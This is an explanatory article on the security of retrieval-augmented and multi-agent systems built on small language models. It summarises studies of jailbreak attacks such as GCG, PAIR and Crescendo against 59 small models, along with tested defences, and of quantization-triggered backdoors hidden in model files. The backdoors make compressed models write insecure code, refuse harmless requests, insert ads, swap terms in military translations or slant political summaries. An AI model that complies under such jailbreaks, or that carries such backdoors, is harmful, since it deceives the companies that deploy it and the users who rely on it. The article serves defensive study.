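# Security of retrieval-augmented generation and multi-agent systems built on small language models

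## Small language models and the systems they are built into

A language model is a program that takes text as input and computes, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that store what it has learned. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters, while a small language model has few enough to run on a laptop, a phone or one modest server. Developers often build small models into larger systems, where one model sorts incoming questions, another answers them from company documents, and several more pass a longer task between them. The security of such a system depends on the models themselves, what each one reads, and what happens to its output.

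There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) covers models from 135 million to 5 billion (5B) parameters. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025), another study of jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model give answers its safety training should refuse), counts 7B and 8B models as small. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) puts the practical range at about 1B to 12B and adds an upper class that reaches 20B. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) sets no parameter count and defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models under 10B. The discussion below also uses 10B as a rough limit, but the sizes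 in each study matter because a finding about 1B models may not hold at 8B.

Memory is the main limit on which models a device can run. An 8B model needs 16 gigabytes for its weights alone at 16 bits per parameter, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Reducing the number of bits per parameter is called quantization. In *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) note that small models generally have weaker world knowledge and reasoning than large ones, which is a reason to pair them with a document search.

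### How a retrieval-augmented system answers a question

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a document collection and places them in the model's input before it answers. Without these passages, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in its weights.

Before any question arrives, software cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A database called the index stores these vectors. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector *q*, and the retriever compares *q* with the vector *d* of each passage. It often uses the cosine of the angle between them, *q·d* / (‖*q*‖‖*d*‖), which is 1 when the two point the same way. The retriever returns the few passages with the highest scores. Some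 retrievers match words instead, or combine both methods. The system then joins the developer's instructions, the passages and the question into one text, the prompt, dropping or shortening passages that do not fit. A language model, called the generator, writes its answer from the prompt.

Two features of this procedure matter for security. First, the similarity score measures how close a passage is to the question but does not measure whether the passage is true, current or written by an authorized author. Second, the prompt is a single stream of text that presents the developer's instructions in the same form as retrieved text that a stranger may have written, so the generator can distinguish them only through its training.

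### How agents pass messages

An agent is a language model that has a role, often has tools or a memory, and acts in several steps. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured text that names the tool and the values to give it. Ordinary program code reads that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The cycle repeats until the model writes that it has finished.

In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task and communicate mostly in text. One agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input, so the first agent's mistakes can reach the second with nothing in the message format to mark them as doubtful. Models seem to need a certain size to work as agents. *APTBench* (2025), a benchmark of agent skills in models that have only been pretrained, found a clear gap between the 1.7B Qwen3 model and those of 4B and more.

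### A help desk as a running example

An invented company runs a help desk for staff and customers. A small router reads each message and sends simple questions ("How do I connect my laptop to the office printer?") to a RAG system with an embedding-based retriever and a 4B generator. It sends longer requests to a planner, a researcher and a writer, which are agents of 8B each. When a customer writes that her March invoice shows the wrong address, the planner breaks the request into steps, the researcher looks up the contract through the retriever and checks the customer's website, and the writer composes a reply. The writer can also send email.

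In security, a component trusts another when it acts on the other's output without checking it. The help desk's components often do this.

| Component | Text it receives | Who or what relies on its output |
|---|---|---|
| Router | The incoming message | The rest of the system, which follows the path it chose |
| Retriever | The question and the indexed documents | The generator and the researcher, which use its passages as reference material |
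| Generator (4B) | The question and the passages | The person who asked |
| Planner (8B) | The incoming message | The researcher and the writer, which carry out its steps |
| Researcher (8B) | The plan, the passages and web pages | The writer, which uses its notes as fact |
| Writer (8B) | The plan and the notes | The mail server, which sends what it writes |

Untrusted text enters through the incoming message, the documents and the web pages that the researcher opens. The documents are the easiest to overlook because they look like company property, but an index may hold a wiki that any employee can edit, manuals from suppliers, and old tickets in the customers' own words. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, draw two trust boundaries in a RAG system. Documents cross the first when they enter the collection, where an attacker's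 text can remain. Retrieved passages cross the second when they enter the prompt, where they can directly influence the output. The help desk's writer, the only component that can send email, never opens web pages itself, but untrusted text can still reach it through notes from an agent that does.

### The economic case for small models

The best-known argument for building a help desk this way, rather than sending everything to one large model, comes from Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA in June 2025. They hold that small models are powerful enough for the language tasks in agent systems, suit those systems better in operation, and cost less for the vast majority of calls. They argue that most calls are narrow and repetitive, such as sorting a request, filling in a form or summarising one type of document. Program code reads the replies, which must follow one strict format, so a model fine-tuned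 (trained further) on that format may do better than a generalist that occasionally uses another. Where a system does need open conversation or general reasoning, they would use small models by default and call a large one sparingly.

Their main efficiency claim is that a 7B model can be served with 10 to 30 times less latency, energy and computation than a model of 70B to 175B. They support that range with one survey and three web articles, so it is better read as an order-of-magnitude estimate than as a measurement. For capability, they rely on published benchmark results, including one in which xLAM-2, an 8B model, surpassed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools.

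Belcak and colleagues propose a six-step procedure for replacing a large model. The developer logs the agent's internal calls, removes personal and other sensitive data from the log, clusters the calls to find recurring tasks, picks candidate small models for each task, fine-tunes them on the logged examples (10,000 to 100,000 usually suffice), and repeats the cycle as usage changes. Because the log collects in one place whatever users and documents have put into prompts, the paper recommends encryption, access controls and anonymisation. Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could take over 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, all open-source agents. These estimates are judgements based on each agent's design, as they did not replace the calls and measure the result.

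Belcak and colleagues respond to three opposing views. The first is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation at any language task, because general understanding grows with scale. They answer that scaling studies hold the model's architecture fixed and leave out fine-tuning, and that agents break work into pieces too simple for deep understanding to matter. The second view, an economic one, is that a provider can keep one large shared model busy all day, while a company's specialised small model may sit idle and someone must be paid to maintain it. They concede that this depends on the case and is still unsettled. The third view is that small-model agents could become the norm in principle, but large models have too great a head start in practice and investment. They accept this as a distinct possibility.

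NVIDIA has a commercial interest because it sells chips that run models of every size and software for serving them. The paper also cites NVIDIA's own models and products among its evidence. The authors state in a footnote that their views are their own, and they promise to publish the criticism they receive.

### Testing the claim on a working system

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tried the idea on Wactorz, an open-source multi-agent system that controls devices in real buildings. They separated five kinds of model call: recognising what the user wants, classifying a request, turning a command into device actions, planning an automation, and writing the code for it. They tested nine models on 280 cases, ranging from a model with 0.8B parameters to Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet 5. They report no fine-tuning, so the study tests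 ready-made models in narrow roles rather than all six steps.

The result partly supports Belcak and colleagues. In a live trial, a setup that sent only planning and code-writing to the hosted model completed 39 of 43 cases, the same number as sending every call there, at 28% of the cost. Running everything locally completed 35. But the local model appears to have been Gemma4 26B, judging from the paper's comparison with its offline scores. That model is larger than what is usually called small, although it uses only about 4B of its parameters for each token. The trial also covered only one building and relied on a single unblinded judge, and NVIDIA supplied the hardware through an academic grant.

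An average score hides how the smaller models failed. The test included requests for devices that the building did not have, where the right response is to do nothing. Gemma4 E2B acted on 87.2% of these requests and Qwen3.5 2B on 66.7%. Qwen3.5 4B erred in the other direction and did nothing on 72.7% of the requests it should have carried out, while the 0.8B model returned the same empty list for all 116 device commands. Restricting the output to devices that exist would have stopped few of the unwanted actions, because 53 of the 70 calls that models made on impossible requests named a real device, but the wrong one. In a help desk system, the equivalent error would be sending an email to a real customer who had not asked for it.

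Siraj and Barbati (2026) raise a separate objection in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, arguing that energy per call is a misleading measure when a task succeeds only if every step does. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. In their example, a small model gets 95% of steps right and a larger one 99%, and the small model uses a tenth of the energy per call. Over 20 steps, the small model completes the task with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and the larger one with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. The small model therefore needs about 2.8 attempts per success and the larger one about 1.2, which reduces the small model's energy advantage from tenfold to about fourfold. If a failed attempt uses as much energy as a successful one, the two models use the same energy per completed task at roughly 56 steps, where (0.99/0.95)ⁿ = 10. For longer tasks, the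 larger model uses less.

Their pilot measured the energy use of 15 open models on two synthetic tasks. At 20 steps, a 3B model used a tenth as much energy per completed task as a 27B model, but at 100 steps, a 1.7B model used almost four times as much as an 8B model. Retrying is also safe only if a failed attempt does no harm, which is a reasonable assumption for a search but a doubtful one for sending an email.

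### What organisations actually run

Evidence from production systems is less favourable to small models than the argument would suggest. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents between April and November 2025. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, mostly the strongest available. They said running costs were negligible compared with the wages of the experts whose time the agents saved. One team sent simple subtasks to smaller models, and another fine-tuned an open model because hosted models were too expensive for its volume of work. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and the findings may be dated because the field changes considerably within a year.

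Two of their other figures are closer to the help desk example. Of the surveyed systems, 59% combined several models, and 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Siraj and Barbati's calculations favour the small model on short runs, so the low uptake is probably due more to labour costs and reliability than to energy or price per task.

Company interviews don't cover people who download a model and run it themselves. Some of these people use Ollama, a popular program for serving models on one's own hardware, and some of their servers can be reached over the internet. Ollama's interface has no built-in authentication. A standard installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the usual way to run it in a Docker container (a packaged copy of the software) opens it to the network, and many tutorials recommend a setting that does the same. In *Ollama in the Wild*,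 Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the public IPv4 internet daily for a year and found 10,473 reachable servers on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last, 13 February 2026.

Cumulative counts are much larger. Xu and colleagues counted 152,137 addresses over the whole year, and *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys published in January 2026, reports 175,108 hosts over 293 days. Half of the addresses in the year-long scan responded on five days or fewer, and one machine can appear under several addresses. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports a single-day count of 21,100 hosts from around September 2025, so 15,000 to 20,000 at any one time seems a fair estimate. None of the scans can detect servers behind a firewall, which may well be the majority.

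Many of the models on these servers are small. The most common in the year-long scan was a 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, followed by a 1.5B DeepSeek model and an embedding model of the kind that retrievers use. SentinelLABS found that the 8B to 14B size range was the most common, on 26% of hosts, closely followed by 1B to 3B and 4B to 7B. Of the quantizations it observed, 72% were 4-bit. It also saw pairings of chat and embedding models that suggest RAG systems. The software on 48% of hosts reported support for tool calling, but this does not show that anyone had connected a tool. A company's help desk also cannot be distinguished from a student's experiment in a scan.

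Operators rarely patch these servers. For five known vulnerabilities, Xu and colleagues found that 0.43% to 2.90% of addresses running an affected version had upgraded in place by the end of the scan. An outsider who reached the help desk's 4B generator through such a server could bypass the router and query the model directly, or delete or replace it.

### What counts as a failure, and how studies count it

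Security engineers sort failures by what the system has lost. A system loses confidentiality when information reaches someone who should not have it, even if no attacker is involved. Suppose somebody saves a payroll file in a folder that the help desk indexes. An employee asks about pay bands, the retriever returns a colleague's salary as the closest match, and the generator quotes it.

A system loses integrity when its content or actions are no longer what its owners intended. Suppose an intruder edits the wiki page on password resets to show a different telephone number. The generator repeats that number, and employees who call it give their passwords to a stranger.

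Availability is lost when people cannot get the service. A confusing ticket can make the planner and the researcher send the same request back and forth while everyone else's questions wait in the queue. Availability is also lost when a component returns nothing useful, as when the 0.8B model in the Wactorz test returned 116 empty lists.

Most experiments on deliberate attacks report an attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. This rate depends heavily on who or what judges success. In jailbreak tests, the judge is often another model. Wang and colleagues use a 13B classifier to mark each response safe or unsafe, and they add measures of repetition and fluency because small models sometimes produce garbled text that an automatic judge misclassifies. Two studies that use different judges or different questions can report different rates for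 the same model without either being wrong.

The rate also doesn't measure the chance that a real system will come to harm. It leaves out how likely anyone is to attack, how much damage a successful attack would do, and how often the same failure happens without an attack. A low rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep writing to the help desk. An attack that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 50 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Other parts of the system can make an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose a planted document changes the generator's answer in 80% of the cases where it reaches the prompt, but the retriever selects it for only one relevant question in ten. The rate is 80% for the generator and 8% for the help desk, and a study could report either as its attack success rate.

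## Jailbreak tests on 59 small models

Anyone who can message the help desk can try to get past the safety training of its 4B generator. Wang and colleagues measured how often such attempts succeed on small models, in a study whose current version appears at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026. They tested 59 models from 15 families, with 135M to 5B parameters, all trained to follow instructions. They asked each model 70 harmful questions in 12 different ways. For comparison, they ran the same tests on two larger models, Qwen3-14B and StableLM-2-12B.

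Across the 12 jailbreak methods, 36 of the 59 models (61.0%) had an average attack success rate above 40%. When the researchers asked the questions without a jailbreak, 22 models (37.3%) gave harmful answers to more than half of them.

Wang and colleagues tested each model alone, without retrieval, tools, routing or multi-agent use, so their rates apply to individual models rather than whole systems. A retrieved passage can cause an unsafe answer without any jailbreak. Instructions hidden in a passage are a separate kind of attack, with its own relationship to model size.

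### How the attacks work

Safety training makes a model likely to refuse a harmful question. A jailbreak changes the text before the answer so that another response becomes more likely than a refusal. One of the 12 methods asks the plain question as a baseline, and the other 11 are attacks that differ in how much the attacker must know about the model.

Five of the attacks are white-box, meaning they need the model's weights. They append a string of tokens to the question to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. They find this string using the gradient, a calculation of how each change to the input would affect the output. Once the model has begun by agreeing, the harmful content is often the most likely continuation. GCG is the best known of the five, and the others (AutoPrompt, PEZ, GBDA and UAT) differ mainly in how they search. The strings tend to look like gibberish,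 which makes them easier to detect.

Two gray-box attacks need only the model's next-token probabilities. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreak prompts and alters them over several generations, keeping the versions that work best. SimpleAdaptive combines an elaborate template with an ending found by random search.

The remaining four are black-box attacks, which only require sending text and reading the reply. HumanJailbreaks inserts the question into ready-made templates. PAP rewrites the question using persuasion techniques, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite it repeatedly in response to the target's answers. Crescendo is the only attack that takes several turns. It starts with a harmless question on the same subject and moves towards the harmful one by building on the model's earlier replies.

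The help desk's customers see only its replies, but they aren't limited to black-box attacks if the company uses an open model. An attacker can download the same weights and prepare a white-box attack on their own computer. On Wang and colleagues' server, GCG took about 20 minutes per question and PAIR about five. Reusing a prompt that somebody else has already made avoids that preparation time.

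### Results by family and by type of question

The families differ greatly on plain questions but much less on the attack that works best against each. The table shows seven of the 15 families and the two larger models. Ranges run from the lowest to the highest rate among a family's models, and the last column gives the highest rate any method reached on any one model.

| Family or model | Models and sizes | Plain questions | Average of 12 methods | Highest single rate |
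|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5, from 270M to 2B | 11–24% | 20–39% | 93% |
| Phi-3 and Phi-4 | 4, all 3.8B | 14–20% | 28–37% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2, 1B and 3B | 21–27% | 29–39% | 89% |
| MiniCPM | 5, from 1B to 4B | 16–46% | 35–61% | 87% |
| TinyLlama | 7, all 1.1B | 47–73% | 26–59% | 79% |
| H2O-Danube | 6, from 500M to 4B | 41–63% | 51–63% | 87% |
| StableLM | 3, from 1.6B to 3B | 30–76% | 53–68% | 84% |
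| Qwen3-14B | Larger comparison | 20% | 41% | 96% |
| StableLM-2-12B | Larger comparison | 19% | 51% | 94% |

Gemma and Phi are among the most resistant families, with an average success rate across attack methods below 40% for every model. But SimpleAdaptive succeeded on 93% of the questions against the 1B Gemma 3 model and on 87% against both versions of Phi-3-mini, so the average understates the risk from an attacker who can try several methods. PAIR was the most effective method overall, with a success rate above 60% on most models.

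Both larger models also exceed the 40% threshold, so it does not separate small models from large ones. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, because at least three of the 36 small models above it exceed it by less than one percentage point. The larger models' advantage is on plain questions. StableLM-2-12B gave harmful answers to 19% of these, compared with 76% and 61% for the two 1.6B models in the same series.

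Some of the lowest attack success rates come from models that are too weak to follow the attack. The 0.5B MobiLlama model gave harmful answers to 53% of the plain questions but to only 1% under Crescendo and none under AutoDAN. When Wang and colleagues scored how relevant the replies were to the attacker's request, the model families that seemed to resist complex attacks had the least relevant replies. Gemma 3 270M has the lowest average rate of all 59 models, and its rate was zero under AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, the two attacks that worked best on Gemma 3 1B. Its limited ability probably explains part of these low rates. Questions in Bengali and Swahili rarely succeeded because many of the models cannot write coherent text in those languages.

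The success rate also varied with the subject of the question. Averaged over models and methods, it was 61% for questions about government decisions, 60% for illegal activity and for economic harm, and 17.5% for health advice. Each category has only five questions, and the 95% confidence intervals average about 27 points wide. The interval for legal opinions runs from 8% to 55%. This is enough precision to separate the highest categories from the lowest, but not to rank those in between. The low figure for health might also reflect the judge's criteria for harm, since a generic medical answer looks innocent.

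To check that 70 questions were enough, Wang and colleagues put plain questions from five other collections to the models, and the same families were weak throughout. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) had earlier found much the same split between families, though with different rates of harmful answers. Their study, *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, the February 2025 preprint of what became *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 models of up to 4B parameters and three of 7B to 8B against five attacks. TinyLlama gave harmful answers to 64% of their plain questions, close to the 71% that Wang and colleagues found for its latest version. The results differed more for Llama 3.2 1B (2% in the earlier study and 21% in the later one) and Phi-3-mini (1% and 14%). The studies used different questions and different judges, and neither shows which difference accounts for the gap.

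### What the judge counts as a success

Wang and colleagues used the 13B classifier from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, and cite a published figure of 93.19% for its agreement with human judgement. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, later measured a lower figure, 88.3%, on 400 answers labelled by people. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the classifier with human majority votes on 596 answers. The classifier detected 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were not harmful, so it tends to overcount successful jailbreaks.

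Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that really are harmful), which is 0.835 here. A reported 40% then becomes about 33%. Applying this to all 59 averages would cut the number of models above 40% from 36 to roughly 20, but this is only illustrative because the judge's error varies by model. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports false-positive rates for the same classifier ranging from 1% on GPT-4o, through 6% on Llama 3 8B, to 43% on a model protected by a defence called circuit breaking. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), the classifier agreed with human labels only 78.3% of the time, but a third of that test consisted of harmless examples, which produced many of the errors. Wang and colleagues asked only harmful questions, so 78.3% is probably too low for their study.

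The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than their success rates. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) scored 79 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to large proprietary systems, once with a simple list of refusal phrases and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The two sets of success rates correlated at 0.86. However, they did not include the HarmBench classifier, and garbled text from small models is still hard for any judge to score.

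Wang and colleagues counted how many of the three-word sequences in each successful answer were repeats. Most of the weaker families exceeded 40%, the Dolly model reached 80%, and the two larger models stayed below 5%. When asked for ways to hurt people, for example, a TinyLlama model repeated a generic phrase about sharp objects. The classifier can reasonably mark such an answer unsafe even though it gives an attacker nothing usable. Standard fluency measures do not detect this repetition because repeated text is easy to predict and therefore scores well. A judge can also overlook harmful content in a garbled answer.

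Jailbreak success rates for the weakest model families overstate the risk that a model will help a criminal, because they count harmful answers that are useless in practice. Such an answer still matters to the help desk if a customer publishes a screenshot of it.

### Size, training and what the correlations can show

Wang and colleagues conclude that training details influence resistance more than size does. They tested this with Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which compares two rankings of the models and is +1 if they match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For size and average attack success rate, ρ was +0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the amount of training text did not reliably predict the average success rate either (ρ = −0.24, not significant after correction for the 65 correlations they calculated). The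 correlations therefore support the claim that size predicts little within this range, but do not show that training predicts more.

The average also hides opposing trends. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, gave fewer harmful answers to plain questions (ρ = −0.71) but more under SimpleAdaptive (+0.55) and Crescendo (+0.54). Larger models also tended to be more vulnerable to those two attacks (+0.50 and +0.41). The researchers suggest that more capable models recognise obviously harmful requests more often but are also better at following elaborate ones. A longer context window, which lets a model read more text at once, also seems to increase vulnerability. On the three attacks that use long text, success rates were roughly 12 to 16 points higher for the 128,000-token version of Phi-3-mini than for the 4,000-token version.

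Yi and colleagues describe larger models as safer, and the 13 small models in their study did have a higher average under attack than the three larger ones, about 31% against 25%. But within the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 series, the average under attack rose with size. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 34% at 0.5B to 42% at 1.5B and 50% at 3B, while harmful answers to plain questions fell from 8% to 1%. For Llama 3.2, it rose from 7% at 1B to 24% at 3B. These results fit Wang and colleagues' explanation better than the claim that larger models are safer.

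The model families differ in data, architecture and safety training as well as size, so a flat trend across them cannot show the effect of size alone. The 59 models are also not independent observations, since seven are versions of TinyLlama and twelve are Qwen models. No correction removes these limits, but comparisons between closely related models give stronger evidence about the effects of training.

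After supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model from example answers, some developers add direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. For the 2B MiniCPM model, the average success rate was 42% after fine-tuning alone and 61% with DPO added, and harmful answers to plain questions rose from 19% to 46%. The average rose less for the 1.8B H2O-Danube models, from 53% to 63% in the first generation and from 56% to 63% in the second. The first generation's rate of harmful answers to plain questions hardly changed. Models trained with DPO often began with a refusal and then complied.

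Wang and colleagues suspect that the preference data rewarded helpfulness without enough examples of justified refusal. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4-mini also went through DPO and are among the most resistant models on their list, which supports blaming the data rather than DPO itself. The developers may instead have changed other things between the two releases, but this explanation is untested.

The evidence is stronger for distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average attack success rate of 29%. Two other 1.5B models, distilled from the same family of teachers but with examples of reasoning about safety, had rates of 6.7% and 1.6%. The rate counts only harmful answers, so it does not show whether these two also refuse more harmless questions. In Yi and colleagues' study, an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave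 harmful answers to 47% of plain questions, compared with 6% for Llama 3 8B. Ordinary quantization, by contrast, did not noticeably weaken the Qwen2.5 models in either study and sometimes lowered the attack success rate slightly.

A controlled experiment on 1B models gives firmer support for the role of training data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with models pretrained on 25 different collections of data, with three runs per collection that differed only in random seed. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which made 150 models. Pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse, the individual run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. The uncertainty intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the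 data), and the experiment does not address how rates change with size.

Chance had an even larger effect on which jailbreaks worked. Two copies of one pretraining run, given separate safety training, were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for two pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, for runs on different data. Of 91 attack templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs trained on the same data. Chance in a single run may therefore explain part of why Wang and colleagues find that one released model resists AutoDAN and another does not. A company that replaces its 4B generator with a retrained version would have to test it again, even if the developer kept the same data and safety training.

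### Five defences

Wang and colleagues tested four defences that act on the prompt and one that retrains the model. The first prompt defence uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. A 124M-parameter model scores the prompt in a sliding window, and the defence rejects the prompt if any window is too improbable. This cut the success rate of GCG, which appends gibberish to the prompt, to nearly zero. The success rates of PAIR and PAP, which write ordinary sentences, were almost unchanged. The defence also doesn't stop plain harmful questions, because the researchers set the threshold to let them through.

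Llama Guard 3-1B, a small model trained to recognise unsafe text, roughly halved the success of most attacks but reduced SimpleAdaptive's success by only 2%. It also needed about 2.9 gigabytes of memory in the tests. The weights of a 4B generator stored at 4 bits take about 2 gigabytes, so on a small device the guard could need more memory than the model it protects.

Retokenization splits the words of the prompt into unusual fragments, which breaks up the patterns that many attacks depend on. It lowered the average rate to about 20% for most attacks, though StableLM models stayed between 20% and 60%. It may also make the model misinterpret prompts, including an employee's legitimate questions. In one test, a 1B model interpreted "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless but irrelevant answer.

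Self-Reminder adds sentences to the prompt that ask the model to be responsible. It reduced the success rate by at most 16% for any attack. It helped most with models that were already fairly resistant, and the success rate rose slightly for the MobileLLaMA family.

Yi and colleagues had better results with a larger guard. When Llama-Guard-3-8B filtered incoming prompts, the success rates of two attacks on four small models fell from 20–80% to 0–2%. But the same classifier also judged whether the attacks had succeeded, so the filter and the score would both miss any type of harm it fails to recognise. SmoothLLM, which makes several slightly altered copies of a prompt and combines the replies, reduced the success rates to 0–20%. Yi and colleagues did not test either defence against attacks that take several turns.

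The fifth defence Wang and colleagues tested, R2D2, fine-tunes the model to refuse a changing pool of jailbreak prompts. They used prompts from SimpleAdaptive to train three of the weaker models, with 500M, 1.6B and 4B parameters. The average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%, and SimpleAdaptive stopped working altogether, but PAIR still succeeded on 21% of questions and PAP on 19%.

Crescendo worked almost as well after the training as before, when it averaged about 43% on these three models. Wang and colleagues did not test the four prompt defences against Crescendo because those defences process one prompt at a time. The evidence of weakness against multi-turn attacks therefore comes from one defence on three models. The other defences would probably struggle too, since each message in such a conversation can look harmless on its own. A filter that processes the whole conversation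 might do better, but the study did not include one.

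## Model files that turn malicious when compressed

The jailbreak rates above apply only to the version of each model that the researchers ran. Companies often run a different version because they first quantize the downloaded weights, typically to 4 bits, to save memory.

Compressing a model that nobody has tampered with usually changes its behaviour little, and it did not noticeably weaken the Qwen2.5 models in the jailbreak tests. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) found that 4B and 9B Qwen3.5 models called tools about as accurately at 8 and 4 bits as at full precision (the original weights, here 16 bits each). But a publisher can prepare a model file so that the model's behaviour changes when someone compresses it. A company that expects the two versions to behave alike and tests only the full-precision file could miss this change.

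### How two weights become one

In its simplest form, quantization rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step *s*, so that *Q(w) = s* × round(*w/s*). With a step of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, and the compressed file does not store the original value.

Suppose a filter has only two weights and refuses a request when their sum is above 0.65. One file contains the weights 0.34 and 0.34, which add up to 0.68, so the filter refuses. Another contains 0.27 and 0.28, which add up to 0.55, so it answers. Rounding to one decimal place turns both pairs into 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6, so the filter answers in both cases. A company that tested the first file before compressing it would see the filter refuse, but the compressed version it ran would answer the same request.

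Each of the billions of weights in a real model can vary within a small range without changing the compressed file. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that two full-precision models can therefore behave differently and still compress to the same model. They change one weight that affects the output but keep it within its range, so the output changes while the compressed file stays the same. The proof guarantees only that the outputs differ by some amount on at least one input. Experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can make the difference large and useful.

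A backdoor is harmful behaviour built into a model that stays hidden until a particular condition occurs. In a quantization-triggered backdoor, that condition is compression. Many full-precision models compress to the same harmful model, and the attacker publishes one that behaves well before compression. The attack works without access to the company's systems and without help from whoever compresses the file. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports that researchers developed such attacks on image classifiers before extending them to language models.

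### The attack on GGUF files

GGUF is the file format used by Ollama and llama.cpp, another program for running models locally. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 shared models in GGUF's most widely used compressed types, the k-quants, with over 100 million downloads. Volunteers often compress other people's models and upload the results, so many users never handle the full-precision files.

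The k-quants store most weights at 2 to 6 bits and choose the rounding steps for groups of weights together. Changing one weight can therefore alter how its neighbours round, so an attacker cannot calculate exactly how far each weight may move, as earlier attacks on language models did. Egashira and colleagues showed in May 2025 that an estimate is enough for an attack, so the format's complexity does not protect its users.

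Three attacks targeted Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One made the compressed model write insecure code, one made it refuse harmless requests, and one made it mention McDonald's in as many answers as possible. The table shows the 8B results for a single file meant to turn harmful when compressed to any of nine k-quant types.

| Measure | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, compressed |
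|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 100% | 11–44% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21–32% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 24–86% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, so a company comparing the two would have preferred the attacked one. The paper's abstract reports the largest gaps between full precision and compression across the nine compression types: 88.7 points for code, 85.0 for McDonald's and 30.1 for refusals. The smallest gaps for the 8B model were 55.6, 23.0 and 19.5 points, respectively. The two smaller models behaved similarly.

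In a separate test on four models with 1B to 3B parameters, Egashira and colleagues used the attack to remove safety training. The attacked models had jailbreak rates of 0% to 15% at full precision and 75% to 94% when compressed to a common 4-bit type. Their general-knowledge scores stayed within about 1.5 points of the originals', and they refused slightly fewer harmless requests, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed a problem.

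### When the company chooses another quantizer

An outsider who uploads a model does not know which quantizer (the rounding method) its users will choose. In August 2026, Dardini and colleagues tested how much this matters. They prepared four models of about 1B parameters to turn harmful under the 8-bit quantizer INT8, then compressed the same files with the 4-bit quantizers NF4, FP4 and INT4.

Two of the four were translation models, altered to swap the terms for friend and enemy when translating military messages from English to Ukrainian. At full precision, neither swapped any terms. Under INT8, NLLB swapped 84% and M2M100 swapped 86%. Under NF4, the rate fell to 46% for NLLB and 5% for M2M100, and under FP4 it was 5% to 6% for both. NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits, so the number of bits alone does not determine whether the attack works.

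The other two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, were altered to give political summaries a right-wing slant, measured by a ratio that is 1 for a neutral model. Under INT8 the ratio was 1.29 for Llama and 1.21 for Gemma. Under NF4 the right-wing slant disappeared, with ratios of 0.88 and 0.93. The ratios are compared only after subtracting the neutral value of 1, because dividing the NF4 ratios by the INT8 ratios directly would suggest that about 70% of the attack survived.

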